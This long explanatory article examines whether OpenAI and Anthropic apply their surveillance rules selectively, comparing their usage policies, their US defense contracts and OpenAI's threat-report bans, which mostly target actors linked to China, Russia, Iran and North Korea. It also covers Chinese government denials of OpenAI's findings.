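# The charge that US AI labs police surveillance selectively

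## What do the labs' surveillance rules forbid, and what may US agencies do?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, often called labs, each publish a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with the models. The two US labs that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both ban accounts that break their rules and publish threat reports describing the misuse they found. Both have also supplied US defense and intelligence agencies, on different terms from those offered to the general public.

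OpenAI banned a user who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for monitoring travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the Xinjiang region of north-west China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), a case study from its October 2025 threat report, describes the user as "likely connected to a government entity". The proposed tool, a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning of travel by "high-risk" Uyghur-related people, a category that the proposal left undefined. The user did not ask ChatGPT to help build anything, and OpenAI could not confirm what technology the user had in mind or whether any Chinese agency had ever used such a tool. OpenAI framed the ban politically, saying that it wants to stop authoritarian regimes from using AI "to amass power and control their citizens", and to build what it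 calls democratic AI, meaning AI shaped by democratic principles.

Critics reply that the same companies supply the US military and intelligence agencies, which run their own surveillance programs, so the bans follow geopolitics rather than principle. They accuse the labs of selective enforcement, that is, of treating similar cases differently because of who the user is, with no relevant difference to justify it.

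### The two usage policies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect in their current form on 20 November 2026. The privacy section forbids customers to aggregate, monitor or profile people's private or sensitive information without their authorization. It also lists things that customers may "never" do, and the list makes no distinction between kinds of customer. They may not build facial recognition databases without consent or use biometrics to identify people remotely and in real time in public spaces. They also may not classify individuals by their social behavior or personal traits, or predict from a person's traits or profile alone whether they will commit a crime.

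OpenAI also forbids any use of its services for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". Law enforcement is a new addition to the rule, so police departments now need OpenAI's approval too. The October 2025 version, which survives in a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* kept by the software company Databricks, named only national security and intelligence.

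Under the heading "OpenAI-approved use", OpenAI reserves the right to grant specific partners "case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions" in the policy, and gives national security, intelligence and law enforcement as its example. This government exception lets a government customer do, with approval, what the policy otherwise forbids. OpenAI weighs the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's promises to comply, and each exception covers only the partner, use and conditions it approved. OpenAI does not list which restrictions it is willing to lift, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include the "never" items on privacy. Even with an exception, every customer must keep human judgment and accountability over high-stakes decisions. Customers must also respect the bans on mass domestic surveillance and on evading the law or oversight in a separate document, OpenAI's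 principles for national security work.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers surveillance in much more detail. It forbids users to target or track a person without consent by monitoring their location, biometrics, movements, communications or associations, whether live or through data collected earlier. It gives predictive policing, battlefield management and monitoring in police investigations as examples. It also forbids users to build or improve tools for such surveillance, to pick out content for a government to censor, or to have Claude make or suggest a decision to investigate or arrest someone. The clause on building surveillance tools would have covered the Uyghur proposal almost word for word if someone had brought it to Claude.

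But Anthropic may also adjust its restrictions in contracts with some government customers to suit the customer's "public mission and legal authorities", provided that the contract's restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". The clause doesn't limit these adjustments to particular countries or to democracies. Each lab therefore decides which governments get different terms, and readers can't tell from either policy alone how the lab will decide.

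### What the labs have supplied to US agencies

Anthropic announced its first government exceptions to its usage policy in June 2024, in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. The company said its contracts with "carefully selected government agencies" let them use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Foreign intelligence is information that a state gathers about people, organizations and governments abroad. Anthropic gave benign examples, such as combating human trafficking, exposing covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity in time for diplomacy to work. The rest of the policy stayed in force, including the bans on weapons design, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

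That November, Anthropic joined Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to military and intelligence customers, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to offer Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* quotes a statement promising tools that could quickly process vast amounts of complex data and "dramatically improve intelligence analysis". The Defense Department (called the Department of War by the government since September 2025) began using a version named Claude Gov through partner platforms in March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

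Large direct contracts followed in the summer of 2025. In July, Anthropic signed a two-year contract worth up to $200 million with the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI's prototype contract had the same ceiling and length, based on files that The Intercept, a US news site, obtained by suing for public records. Google and xAI signed similar deals. The uses included logistics, intelligence decision-making and general "warfighting". OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes the work more mildly, as a pilot on how frontier AI can transform the department's operations.

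The files also include an expanded version of OpenAI's contract, in which the department sought a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom refuse a military user's request. A separate document suggests that OpenAI accepted this version on 6 February 2026, but OpenAI told Biddle that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the files is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this version was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The clause is therefore only weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to, though it is good evidence of what the department wanted.

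Anthropic's exceptions had grown in the meantime. In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported a plan to let customers such as the Defense Department use Claude Gov to conduct cyber operations, with a human in the loop, and to let Claude make recommendations about foreign intelligence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026, the terms for the department's platform partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic had kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans throughout.

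Those two restrictions led to the break. In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can achieve in ways existing law did not address. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more about US persons (chiefly citizens and permanent residents) than its user intended. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, and it refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed his department to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for vendors that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. The scope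 of Anthropic's stand matters to the charge of selective enforcement because the company was protecting Americans and had already agreed to intelligence work on foreigners.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the same day, 27 February, for use on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the main clauses. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", in effect the formula that Anthropic had turned down, but OpenAI also set limits. When the department handles private information for intelligence, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional bar on unreasonable searches), the main US surveillance statutes and orders, and directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose". For US persons, the original text ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information.

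OpenAI and the department tightened the contract on 2 March. The added language says the system must never be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons or nationals. The department accepted that this excludes deliberate tracking with purchased personal data, such as location records from data brokers. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service. OpenAI added that any "services to those agencies would require a new agreement", so the two sides could still let the NSA in by signing one. The ban does not cover surveillance that sweeps up Americans unintentionally, and it usually does not cover foreign visitors to the United States, because they are usually not US persons. OpenAI says its own monitoring software and security-cleared staff provide additional protection, but how well such limits would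 hold in practice is a separate dispute.

By December 2026 the two companies had very different relationships with the department. On 31 August, after months of security testing, the department approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work, Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. It runs on GenAI.mil, a platform for about three million military and civilian staff. xAI's Grok was arriving alongside it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT*.

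The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached conflicting results. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and noted that officials were at that time discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one, but the California ruling stayed in effect (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the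 full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because that court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

### OpenAI's principles for national security work

In July 2026 OpenAI published its Principles for National Security Partnerships, which its usage policy now cites. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the principles apply to current and future partnerships, including its existing work with the Defense Department. OpenAI commits to refusing support for mass domestic surveillance, for high-stakes decisions (including the use of force) made without appropriate human judgment and accountability, and for uses that evade legal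 obligations or oversight. The principles contain no blanket ban on intelligence operations or offensive military operations.

OpenAI will not support domestic use of AI for "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". It also rules out inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them, retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights, and fabricating evidence. Surveillance counts as domestic when a government conducts it on "its own population or other people within its jurisdiction".

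OpenAI's Principles protect more people than the contract does. They cover a Chinese student in Boston on a temporary visa, because the student is within US jurisdiction, while the contract's clause on "U.S. persons and nationals" generally does not. But the contract can forbid more. It rules out deliberate tracking of a single US person, at least where the law does not say otherwise (the clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws"), while the Principles leave room for monitoring that is both authorized and constrained. The contract is also an agreement with the department, whereas the student in Boston is protected only by the Principles, which are OpenAI's own policy and which OpenAI can revise.

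### The Uyghur proposal under OpenAI's rules

Suppose four users each request a proposal for the same tool, which would match transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" members of an ethnic group. OpenAI imposed the actual ban under an older version of its policy, but the analysis below applies the rules of December 2026.

A Chinese police officer who makes this request without approval breaks OpenAI's rules, because law enforcement use needs the company's review. The rule applies regardless of nationality, so an Ohio sheriff's office that made the same request through ChatGPT without approval would break it too. The privacy rules against profiling also apply. If the officer's ministry sought approval, it would face the ban on mass domestic surveillance, which OpenAI applies "regardless of the partner". A tool that singles out an ethnic group for police attention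 fits the wording about sensitive traits and disadvantage fairly well. OpenAI uses its judgment earlier, when it decides who the user is, and in the real case it had concluded only that a government link was likely.

The second user is a US agency with OpenAI's approval that wants to watch people inside the United States. Approval removes the first obstacle, but only for the use that OpenAI reviewed. The ban on mass domestic surveillance still applies, and it protects everyone in the country, citizen or not. On its face, it rules out the ethnic warning tool for this agency just as it does for the Chinese ministry. OpenAI also forbids automated findings that a person meets the legal standard for surveillance or arrest, so a human would have to decide. If the agency belongs to the Defense Department, the contract also bars intentional surveillance of US persons. It permits domestic law enforcement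 only as far as the law allows, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police.

The answer is less certain if the agency instead asks to match bookings against a list of named suspects, under court orders. That monitoring is authorized and limited, so it may fall outside OpenAI's definition of mass surveillance. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to lift its ordinary privacy rules for a civilian agency such as the FBI. Its policy lists factors to weigh in that decision but doesn't settle it.

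Most of the specific protections disappear when the same agency watches foreigners abroad. Neither the contract's clause nor the ban in the Principles covers these targets, because they are not US persons and are outside US jurisdiction. The ban on inferring sensitive traits does not cover them either, because the whole passage is about "domestic use". OpenAI accepts that states need to gather foreign intelligence "under appropriate limits", but does not spell out the limits. Some general limits remain: the agency needs approval, it must obey US law, humans must answer for high-stakes decisions, and OpenAI will not support gross violations of human rights. The NSA would also need a new agreement before it could use the service that OpenAI provides under the Defense Department contract. But OpenAI would break none of its published rules by approving a tool that warns when members of a foreign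 ethnic group travel on foreign soil. Anthropic's 2024 exceptions drew the line in the same place.

The last user is the government of a US ally that is not a democracy. OpenAI has left itself the most discretion here. It gives priority to partners who share its values and says that alliance with the United States is not enough. But it concedes that some important allies do not fit a framework based on democracy, and says that for them "strategic alignment may matter, but it should not decide the question by itself". OpenAI will also consider democratic governance, human rights, oversight, the legal framework and the risks of the particular deployment. It neither says how much each factor counts nor sets a minimum that a government must meet.

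If OpenAI accepted such a government, the ban on mass domestic surveillance would apply to that government's surveillance of its own population, and a tool for monitoring the ally's own minority should be ruled out, as the Chinese tool was. An autocratic government can authorize nearly anything, so the word "unauthorized" would limit it little. The test would have to rest on whether the monitoring is "unconstrained" or uses people's traits against them, and OpenAI would judge both. For surveillance of people outside its borders, the ally would be in the same position as the US agency. A Chinese ministry could in theory pass through the same review, but it could not show strategic alignment with the United States, the only factor on the list unrelated to how a government treats people.

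## Do the labs' bans fall mainly on rivals of the United States?

By a simple count, they do. Of 37 cases of misuse that OpenAI described in seven threat reports, 28, or about three quarters, point to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Five long reports cover 34 of the cases: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025 and February 2026), *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June and October 2025) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). The other three cases come from two shorter posts, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026).

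| Report | Cases | Likely origin | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 8 | China 2, North Korea 2, Iran 1, Cambodia 2, Ghana and United Arab Emirates 1 | Surveillance 1, influence 3, cyber 1, scam 3 |
| June 2025 | 10 | China 4, Russia 2, Iran 1, North Korea 1, Cambodia 1, Philippines 1 | Influence 6, cyber 2, scam 2 |
| October 2025 | 7 | China 3, Russia 2, North Korea 1, scam centers in several countries 1 | Surveillance 1, influence 2, cyber 3, scam 1 |
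| February 2026 | 7 | China 2, Russia 2, Cambodia 2, several countries 1 | Influence 5 (including "cyber special operations" by Chinese law enforcement), scam 2 |
| June 2026 | 2 | China 2 | Influence 2 |
| August 2026 | 1 | Russia 1 | Influence 1 |
| October 2026 | 2 | Russia 1, Iran 1 | Influence 2 |
| Total | 37 | China 13, Russia 8, North Korea 4, Iran 3, elsewhere 9 | Surveillance 2, influence 21, cyber 6, scam 8 |

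Each case study counts once here, however many accounts it covers. "Influence" means covert efforts to sway public opinion, often through fake accounts. It also includes two cases in which Chinese users posed as consultants to get information from their targets. "Scam" includes schemes to get remote jobs under false identities. "North Korea" covers cases that OpenAI found consistent with North Korean activity but could not firmly attribute.

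A case from a rival country does not necessarily involve its government. Two of the eight Russian cases concern Russian-speaking malware developers, and OpenAI reported no state link for either. Excluding them changes the rivals' share little, to 26 of 37. The latest cases follow the same pattern. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel that some researchers said had falsely claimed them as affiliates (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). In October it banned Russian operators who ran a fake research center in Latin America and Iranian users behind a set of fake journalists (Antoniuk 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

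Six of the nine cases from elsewhere are scams. The other three are influence operations, each involving a company or a hired operator. One of the three was in the Philippines, a treaty ally of the United States, where OpenAI banned accounts connected to the marketing company Comm&Sense Inc in June 2025. The company used ChatGPT to write thousands of short comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos or attacking his vice-president, and its sales pitches described five TikTok channels set up to promote the president's agenda. OpenAI named the company but not its client. So OpenAI does act against covert work that favors a friendly government, at least when a private firm carries it out.

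### The surveillance cases

The charge of selective enforcement concerns surveillance, but OpenAI presented only two of the 37 case studies as surveillance. The October 2025 study covers several users, and one of the June 2026 influence cases includes a request for a monitoring system. Counting each request separately gives four proposed monitoring tools and two attempts to profile particular people, all from users whom OpenAI linked to China. In the five long reports, OpenAI never names an agency of the US or of a US ally as the offender.

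A looser definition of surveillance adds a few more cases, but none involves a US ally. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that Russian accounts had asked for information about German opposition activists and bloggers, including ways to contact them. It also reported that a Chinese influence network had asked for code to extract user profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky.

The February 2025 case, which OpenAI named "Peer Review", went furthest. The users wrote sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant", a social media listening tool that would collect posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. According to the pitches, it looked for calls to join protests about human rights in China and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents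 who were watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify any of this. *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* (Metz, 2025) reported that Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, called the tool the first AI-powered surveillance tool of its kind that the company had uncovered.

In that case, one account used ChatGPT to debug and modify code that appeared designed to run the tool. The tool did not run on OpenAI's models. Its code mostly called Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download and run on their own machines, so banning the accounts took away a coding assistant but did not affect the model the tool used.

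The October 2025 study covered the Uyghur travel-warning proposal and a second tool, a social media "probe". The user promoting the probe asked ChatGPT for project plans and promotional materials. The tool, supposedly for a government client, would scan six Western platforms for "extremist speech" and for ethnic, religious and political content. OpenAI found that the user had not used ChatGPT for monitoring, and could not tell whether a Chinese agency had ever used the probe. Two other users tried to identify individuals. One asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and the other who had organized a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the funders or the organizers.

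In the June 2026 case, the users asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would automatically scrape "harmful" posts by "key persons", store logs, download videos for analysis and send risk alerts. ChatGPT produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but nothing on how to collect it. OpenAI noticed that the users' vocabulary resembled the language of China's public security system but could not establish which institution they worked for.

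OpenAI therefore inferred a state link in each of these cases from language, subject matter and the users' own claims. It also changed the rule it cited. In February 2025 it cited a ban on communications surveillance and unauthorized monitoring, which it said covered work by or on behalf of governments. In October it said the accounts had broken its policies on national security uses. A US agency can satisfy a national security rule by getting OpenAI's approval, so enforcing that rule will tend to catch outsiders even when they do the same things as an approved agency.

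### Do the reports serve OpenAI's lobbying?

The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that OpenAI's threat reports serve its lobbying, shift blame away from its product and normalize its monitoring of users. The June 2026 report is a good test because it came out after her criticism.

In one of its two cases, staff at a private Chinese technology company, probably working for provincial governments, used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips claiming that AI data centers were raising ordinary Americans' electricity bills. They posed as Americans and posted the material on X with links to real news stories. OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread beyond the operators' own accounts, but considered the case significant because they were testing arguments against AI infrastructure, which OpenAI called "a foundation of US technological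 leadership".

OpenAI needs those data centers for its own business. It acknowledged that public concern about energy prices is real and that the debate is legitimate, but a reader could easily conclude, from posts that hardly anyone saw, that opposition to data centers is partly a Chinese project. The other case supports Bender more strongly. OpenAI devoted part of it to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT user data had been compromised, although none of them appeared to have posted text from its models. The accounts had harmed OpenAI's reputation, or tried to, and OpenAI compared them to earlier Chinese campaigns against Western rare-earth mining companies.

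OpenAI's 2025 reports also openly link its findings to its lobbying. In June and October, OpenAI introduced the findings by citing its submission to the White House on the US AI Action Plan, and in February it cited its "Economic Blueprint", another policy document. OpenAI announced its June 2026 report in the "Global Affairs" section of its website, but filed its October 2026 post under "Safety".

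OpenAI's stated reasons for publishing are partly political too. In February 2025 it said that it wanted to support efforts by "U.S. and allied governments", industry partners and others to prevent abuse by adversaries. In June 2026 it wrote about helping the public resist "totalitarianism with AI characteristics", meaning AI used for surveillance, censorship and control. A series written for those governments about their adversaries is unlikely to include a case against one of those governments.

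But OpenAI also gives a practical reason: other companies can act on what it shares, and some have. In one suspected North Korean case, it passed on web addresses that hosted previously unknown malware, and several security vendors now detect the files. In June 2025, a code-hosting company took down a malicious repository after OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI also doesn't usually inflate the threat. It rated most of the influence operations as having little reach, and in October 2025 it lowered its earlier rating of a Russian one.

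Bender's point about blame is harder to settle. OpenAI has repeatedly said that its models gave attackers no new capabilities, and in February 2026 it concluded that AI-written content did not by itself make an operation succeed. That conclusion suits the company, but OpenAI had some evidence for it. A Russian user generated seven posts from a single prompt, and different X accounts published six of them. The most viewed post had more than 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed had 57, on an account with 827. OpenAI has also published findings that reflect badly on its product. For example, it reported that a romance scam, partly automated through its paid developer service, was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month.

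She is right that the whole series depends on OpenAI examining what users type and upload. Its investigators describe work reports, performance reviews, screenshots and the hours at which people were active. OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behavior rather than judging single exchanges, to avoid disturbing ordinary users, but the reports don't include the number of accounts its staff examined and then cleared. OpenAI should give its users that number, since it condemns the monitoring of online speech.

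The bans may still be justified, and a report that helps a company's lobbying can still be accurate. Outsiders have confirmed parts of these reports. The security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had separately described the Chinese hacking groups behind one October 2025 case, and the French agency VIGINUM had studied the Russian operation whose rating OpenAI lowered.

### Other explanations for the skew

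OpenAI does not offer its models in China, so its Chinese users typically connect through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. Because connecting from China already breaks its rules, OpenAI can ban these users without deciding whether a tool they propose counts as unlawful surveillance. It also blocks North Korea. The restriction on China should reduce the number of Chinese users, which makes China's 13 of the 37 cases more striking.

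Visibility probably matters more. Nearly all the published cases involve ordinary ChatGPT accounts, which OpenAI can inspect closely. A violation in its classified work for the Defense Department would be unlikely to appear in a public report. Investigators also recognize foreign operators by signs such as Chinese-language prompts during Chinese business hours, whereas a police analyst in Texas who asked for help with a social media monitoring tool would look like any other American office worker.

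Tips skew the results in the same direction. Several investigations began with a lead from Meta or another industry partner, and a network of US technology companies will mostly pass on the kinds of threats it already tracks.

The government exceptions keep another group of cases out of the statistics, because an approved use is not a violation. An approved agency could do something close to what the Chinese users proposed and not be counted. This explains the skew but does not excuse it, because critics object to who gets approval.

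OpenAI also chooses what to publish. It said the October 2025 surveillance study was based on "a selection of our disruptions" and was a limited snapshot. The cases it left out might include Americans, or they might resemble the published ones.

The remaining possible explanation is that people working for the Chinese state misuse ChatGPT for surveillance more often than others do. This is plausible, given how openly some of these users described their purpose. But the published cases cannot establish it, because OpenAI's reports would give the same impression if this explanation were false and several of the others were true.

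Better data could help answer this question. OpenAI could publish all its surveillance-related bans by country, along with the number of users in each country, and say how many of those bans it left out of its reports. If Americans rarely asked for such tools, that would explain the low number of American cases. If they asked often and kept their accounts, the charge would be much stronger. Figures on how many government requests OpenAI had approved and refused, by country and purpose, would show how much surveillance it allows through exceptions that don't appear in the ban reports. An independent auditor with security clearance could check the classified deployments. With OpenAI's consent, researchers could also submit the same proposal for a monitoring tool from accounts that appeared to belong to police in China, France and the United States, then compare the model's answers and what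 happened to the accounts. They would need to separate out the effect of OpenAI's ban on access from China, perhaps by including another country where OpenAI does not operate.

### Enforcement against the United States and its allies

OpenAI has published a case against a firm from a close US ally before. Its May 2024 report on covert influence operations described two campaigns from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. STOIC, a political campaign firm in Tel Aviv, ran the Israeli campaign and used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments about the war in Gaza, Israel's trade union federation and the Indian election. OpenAI banned the accounts and named the firm. The following month The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned a STOIC campaign aimed at American lawmakers and the US public. The ministry denied this. As with the Philippine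 firm, OpenAI acted against a contractor for running an influence operation, so the case is weak evidence of how it would treat surveillance by an allied state.

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, is a closer parallel. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Smith said Microsoft's review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account, and that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country.

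Microsoft, a US company, enforced a surveillance rule against the military of a close ally, though it kept other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. The case concerned surveillance of foreigners, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's own published limits are weakest. But it came to light only because journalists reported it. In May 2025 Microsoft had said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza, while conceding that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. The case shows that a company can enforce such a rule against a friendly government, but also that violations can easily go unnoticed without outside scrutiny.

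In September 2025 the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic had turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because its policy did not allow the surveillance they wanted to carry out. The policy affected agencies including the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. This is the best evidence against the claim that US labs apply their surveillance rules only to foreign rivals, though it does not show how OpenAI applies its rules. The evidence is also weaker because Anthropic withheld permission rather than banning an account, and because the restriction protected people in the United States, as did the one that Anthropic later defended against the Defense Department.

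Semafor's sources were two anonymous senior officials complaining about the refusals. They suspected Anthropic of enforcing its policy selectively for political reasons, and of keeping its terms vague so that it could interpret them broadly. Critics of the labs also allege selective enforcement, but in Washington's favor. Outsiders cannot properly test either complaint without knowing which requests Anthropic approved, which it refused, and what reasons it gave.

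## How has the Chinese government answered OpenAI's reports?

China's foreign ministry and its embassy in Washington have both dismissed OpenAI's findings as baseless. Between June 2025 and June 2026 they gave reporters at least six replies, most of them a sentence or two long. In those six replies, they did not address the particular accounts OpenAI banned or accuse OpenAI of policing China while sparing the United States.

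The first two replies followed OpenAI's report of 5 June 2025. Reuters updated its story about the report, which is why news accounts differ on whether the foreign ministry responded. Reuters' *OpenAI uncovers more Chinese groups abusing ChatGPT for malicious use* (2025), published on 5 June, reported that the ministry "did not immediately respond". By 6 June it had responded, and Tong (2025) quoted it in a later version of the same story. The ministry said there was "no basis" for OpenAI's claims, and a spokesperson added that China "has consistently opposed the misuse and abuse of artificial intelligence technology". The ministry probably gave the remark directly to Reuters, because its English transcript of that day's briefing, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on June 6, 2025*, does not mention OpenAI.

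In a separate reply on 5 June, embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu said that online activity is "difficult to trace" and asked for conclusions based on "sufficient evidence rather than groundless speculation and accusations" (Orru, 2025, *OpenAI Says Significant Number of Recent ChatGPT Misuses Likely Came From China*). This is the most substantive of the six replies, because Liu made a point about evidence that OpenAI partly concedes. In one of the June cases, a user told ChatGPT that they worked for China's propaganda department, and OpenAI said it had no independent proof of this.

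Liu spoke for the embassy again in October 2025, after OpenAI reported the Uyghur travel-warning proposal. "We oppose groundless attacks and slanders against China," he told CNN, as Lyngaas and Sciutto report in *Suspected Chinese government operatives used ChatGPT to shape mass surveillance proposals*. In the rest of his statement, he praised China's AI laws, its ethical guidelines and its "balance between development and security". CNN quoted nothing from him about Uyghurs or the proposed tool.

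The foreign ministry spoke next, on 26 February 2026, after OpenAI reported that a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement had tried to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she was "not familiar" with the matter and did "not see any basis for this accusation", according to Savov's *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*. She rejected the allegations again the next day as completely groundless, according to Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026). Neither exchange appears in the ministry's English transcripts, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026* and its counterpart for 27 February, so the news agencies are the only source for both.

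The embassy gave the most recent reply in June 2026, when OpenAI reported on Chinese campaigns about tariffs and data centers. It said it was not familiar with the research, but "we firmly oppose any groundless attacks or smears against China", according to Reuters' *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026). It added that Beijing was working to make AI "a force for good and for all". Mao had used the same phrase five days earlier when asked about US-Chinese competition, so the embassy was probably repeating a standard line.

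Mao and the embassy both called OpenAI's findings baseless while saying they were unfamiliar with them. Their statements therefore show China's official position but give no reason to doubt any specific finding.

### How the denials compare with the evidence

Mao was denying one of the most detailed cases OpenAI has published. In it, a user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", a term for covert campaigns against critics of the Communist Party in China and abroad. In mid-October 2025 the user also asked for a plan to discredit Takaichi, who was about to take office and had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China.

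OpenAI reported that the user's outline had six parts. Operators would spread negative comments about Takaichi, send Japanese politicians complaints from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents, and stir up anger over the cost of living. They would also accuse her of far-right leanings, direct public anger at US tariffs, and praise conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October, the user asked it to polish a status report that described the campaign as already running. The status report covered every part of the outline except the one on Inner Mongolia, and listed hashtags that the operators said they had launched.

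OpenAI's investigators then searched public sites for the campaign and found one of the hashtags, which means "right-wing symbiont", on X, the art-sharing site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October. It appeared beside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the harm US tariffs did to Japanese farming. In November, accounts posted the same memes with a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag, and one YouTube channel used both versions. Few people saw the posts. The channel's most popular video had four views, and the top meme on Pixiv had 108.

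The timing makes this the best evidence in the case. The user set out the themes before the posts appeared, so they can't have just noticed someone else's campaign and claimed credit for it. The hashtag is slightly weaker evidence, because the user first mentioned it at about the time it began to spread.

OpenAI also matched several older operations to public material, but these matches were weaker. The user said that operators had faked the death of a dissident, Jie Lijian, with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Such posts circulated in August 2023, but the US broadcaster Voice of America described them that October, so someone uninvolved in the hoax could have known about it. The user also claimed that operators had filed thousands of false complaints to get the X account of another critic, Hui Bo, restricted. OpenAI found that X had restricted the account and that copycat accounts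 were using Hui's name and picture, but it could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints.

One X account links the Takaichi campaign to the harassment of dissidents. It posted the hashtag five times in November 2025. Its only earlier posts were a burst of nine replies in January insulting the human rights group Safeguard Defenders and Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li". The user had described operations against both.

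OpenAI had only the user's word for much of the rest, including the claims that 300 operators worked in the user's province, that similar teams worked elsewhere, and that the teams had experimented with Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. It also had no outside evidence for the most alarming episodes. The user said that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident living in the United States, and a Chinese security official reportedly described forging documents from a US county court to get a social media account taken down. OpenAI wrote that it could not "prove or disprove all the user's claims", some of which only the social media platforms could check.

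Officials who report on their own work have a reason to exaggerate it, but these reports also recorded failures, which makes them more believable. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the Takaichi campaign's accounts within days. The user's unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them drew over 300 shares or comments.

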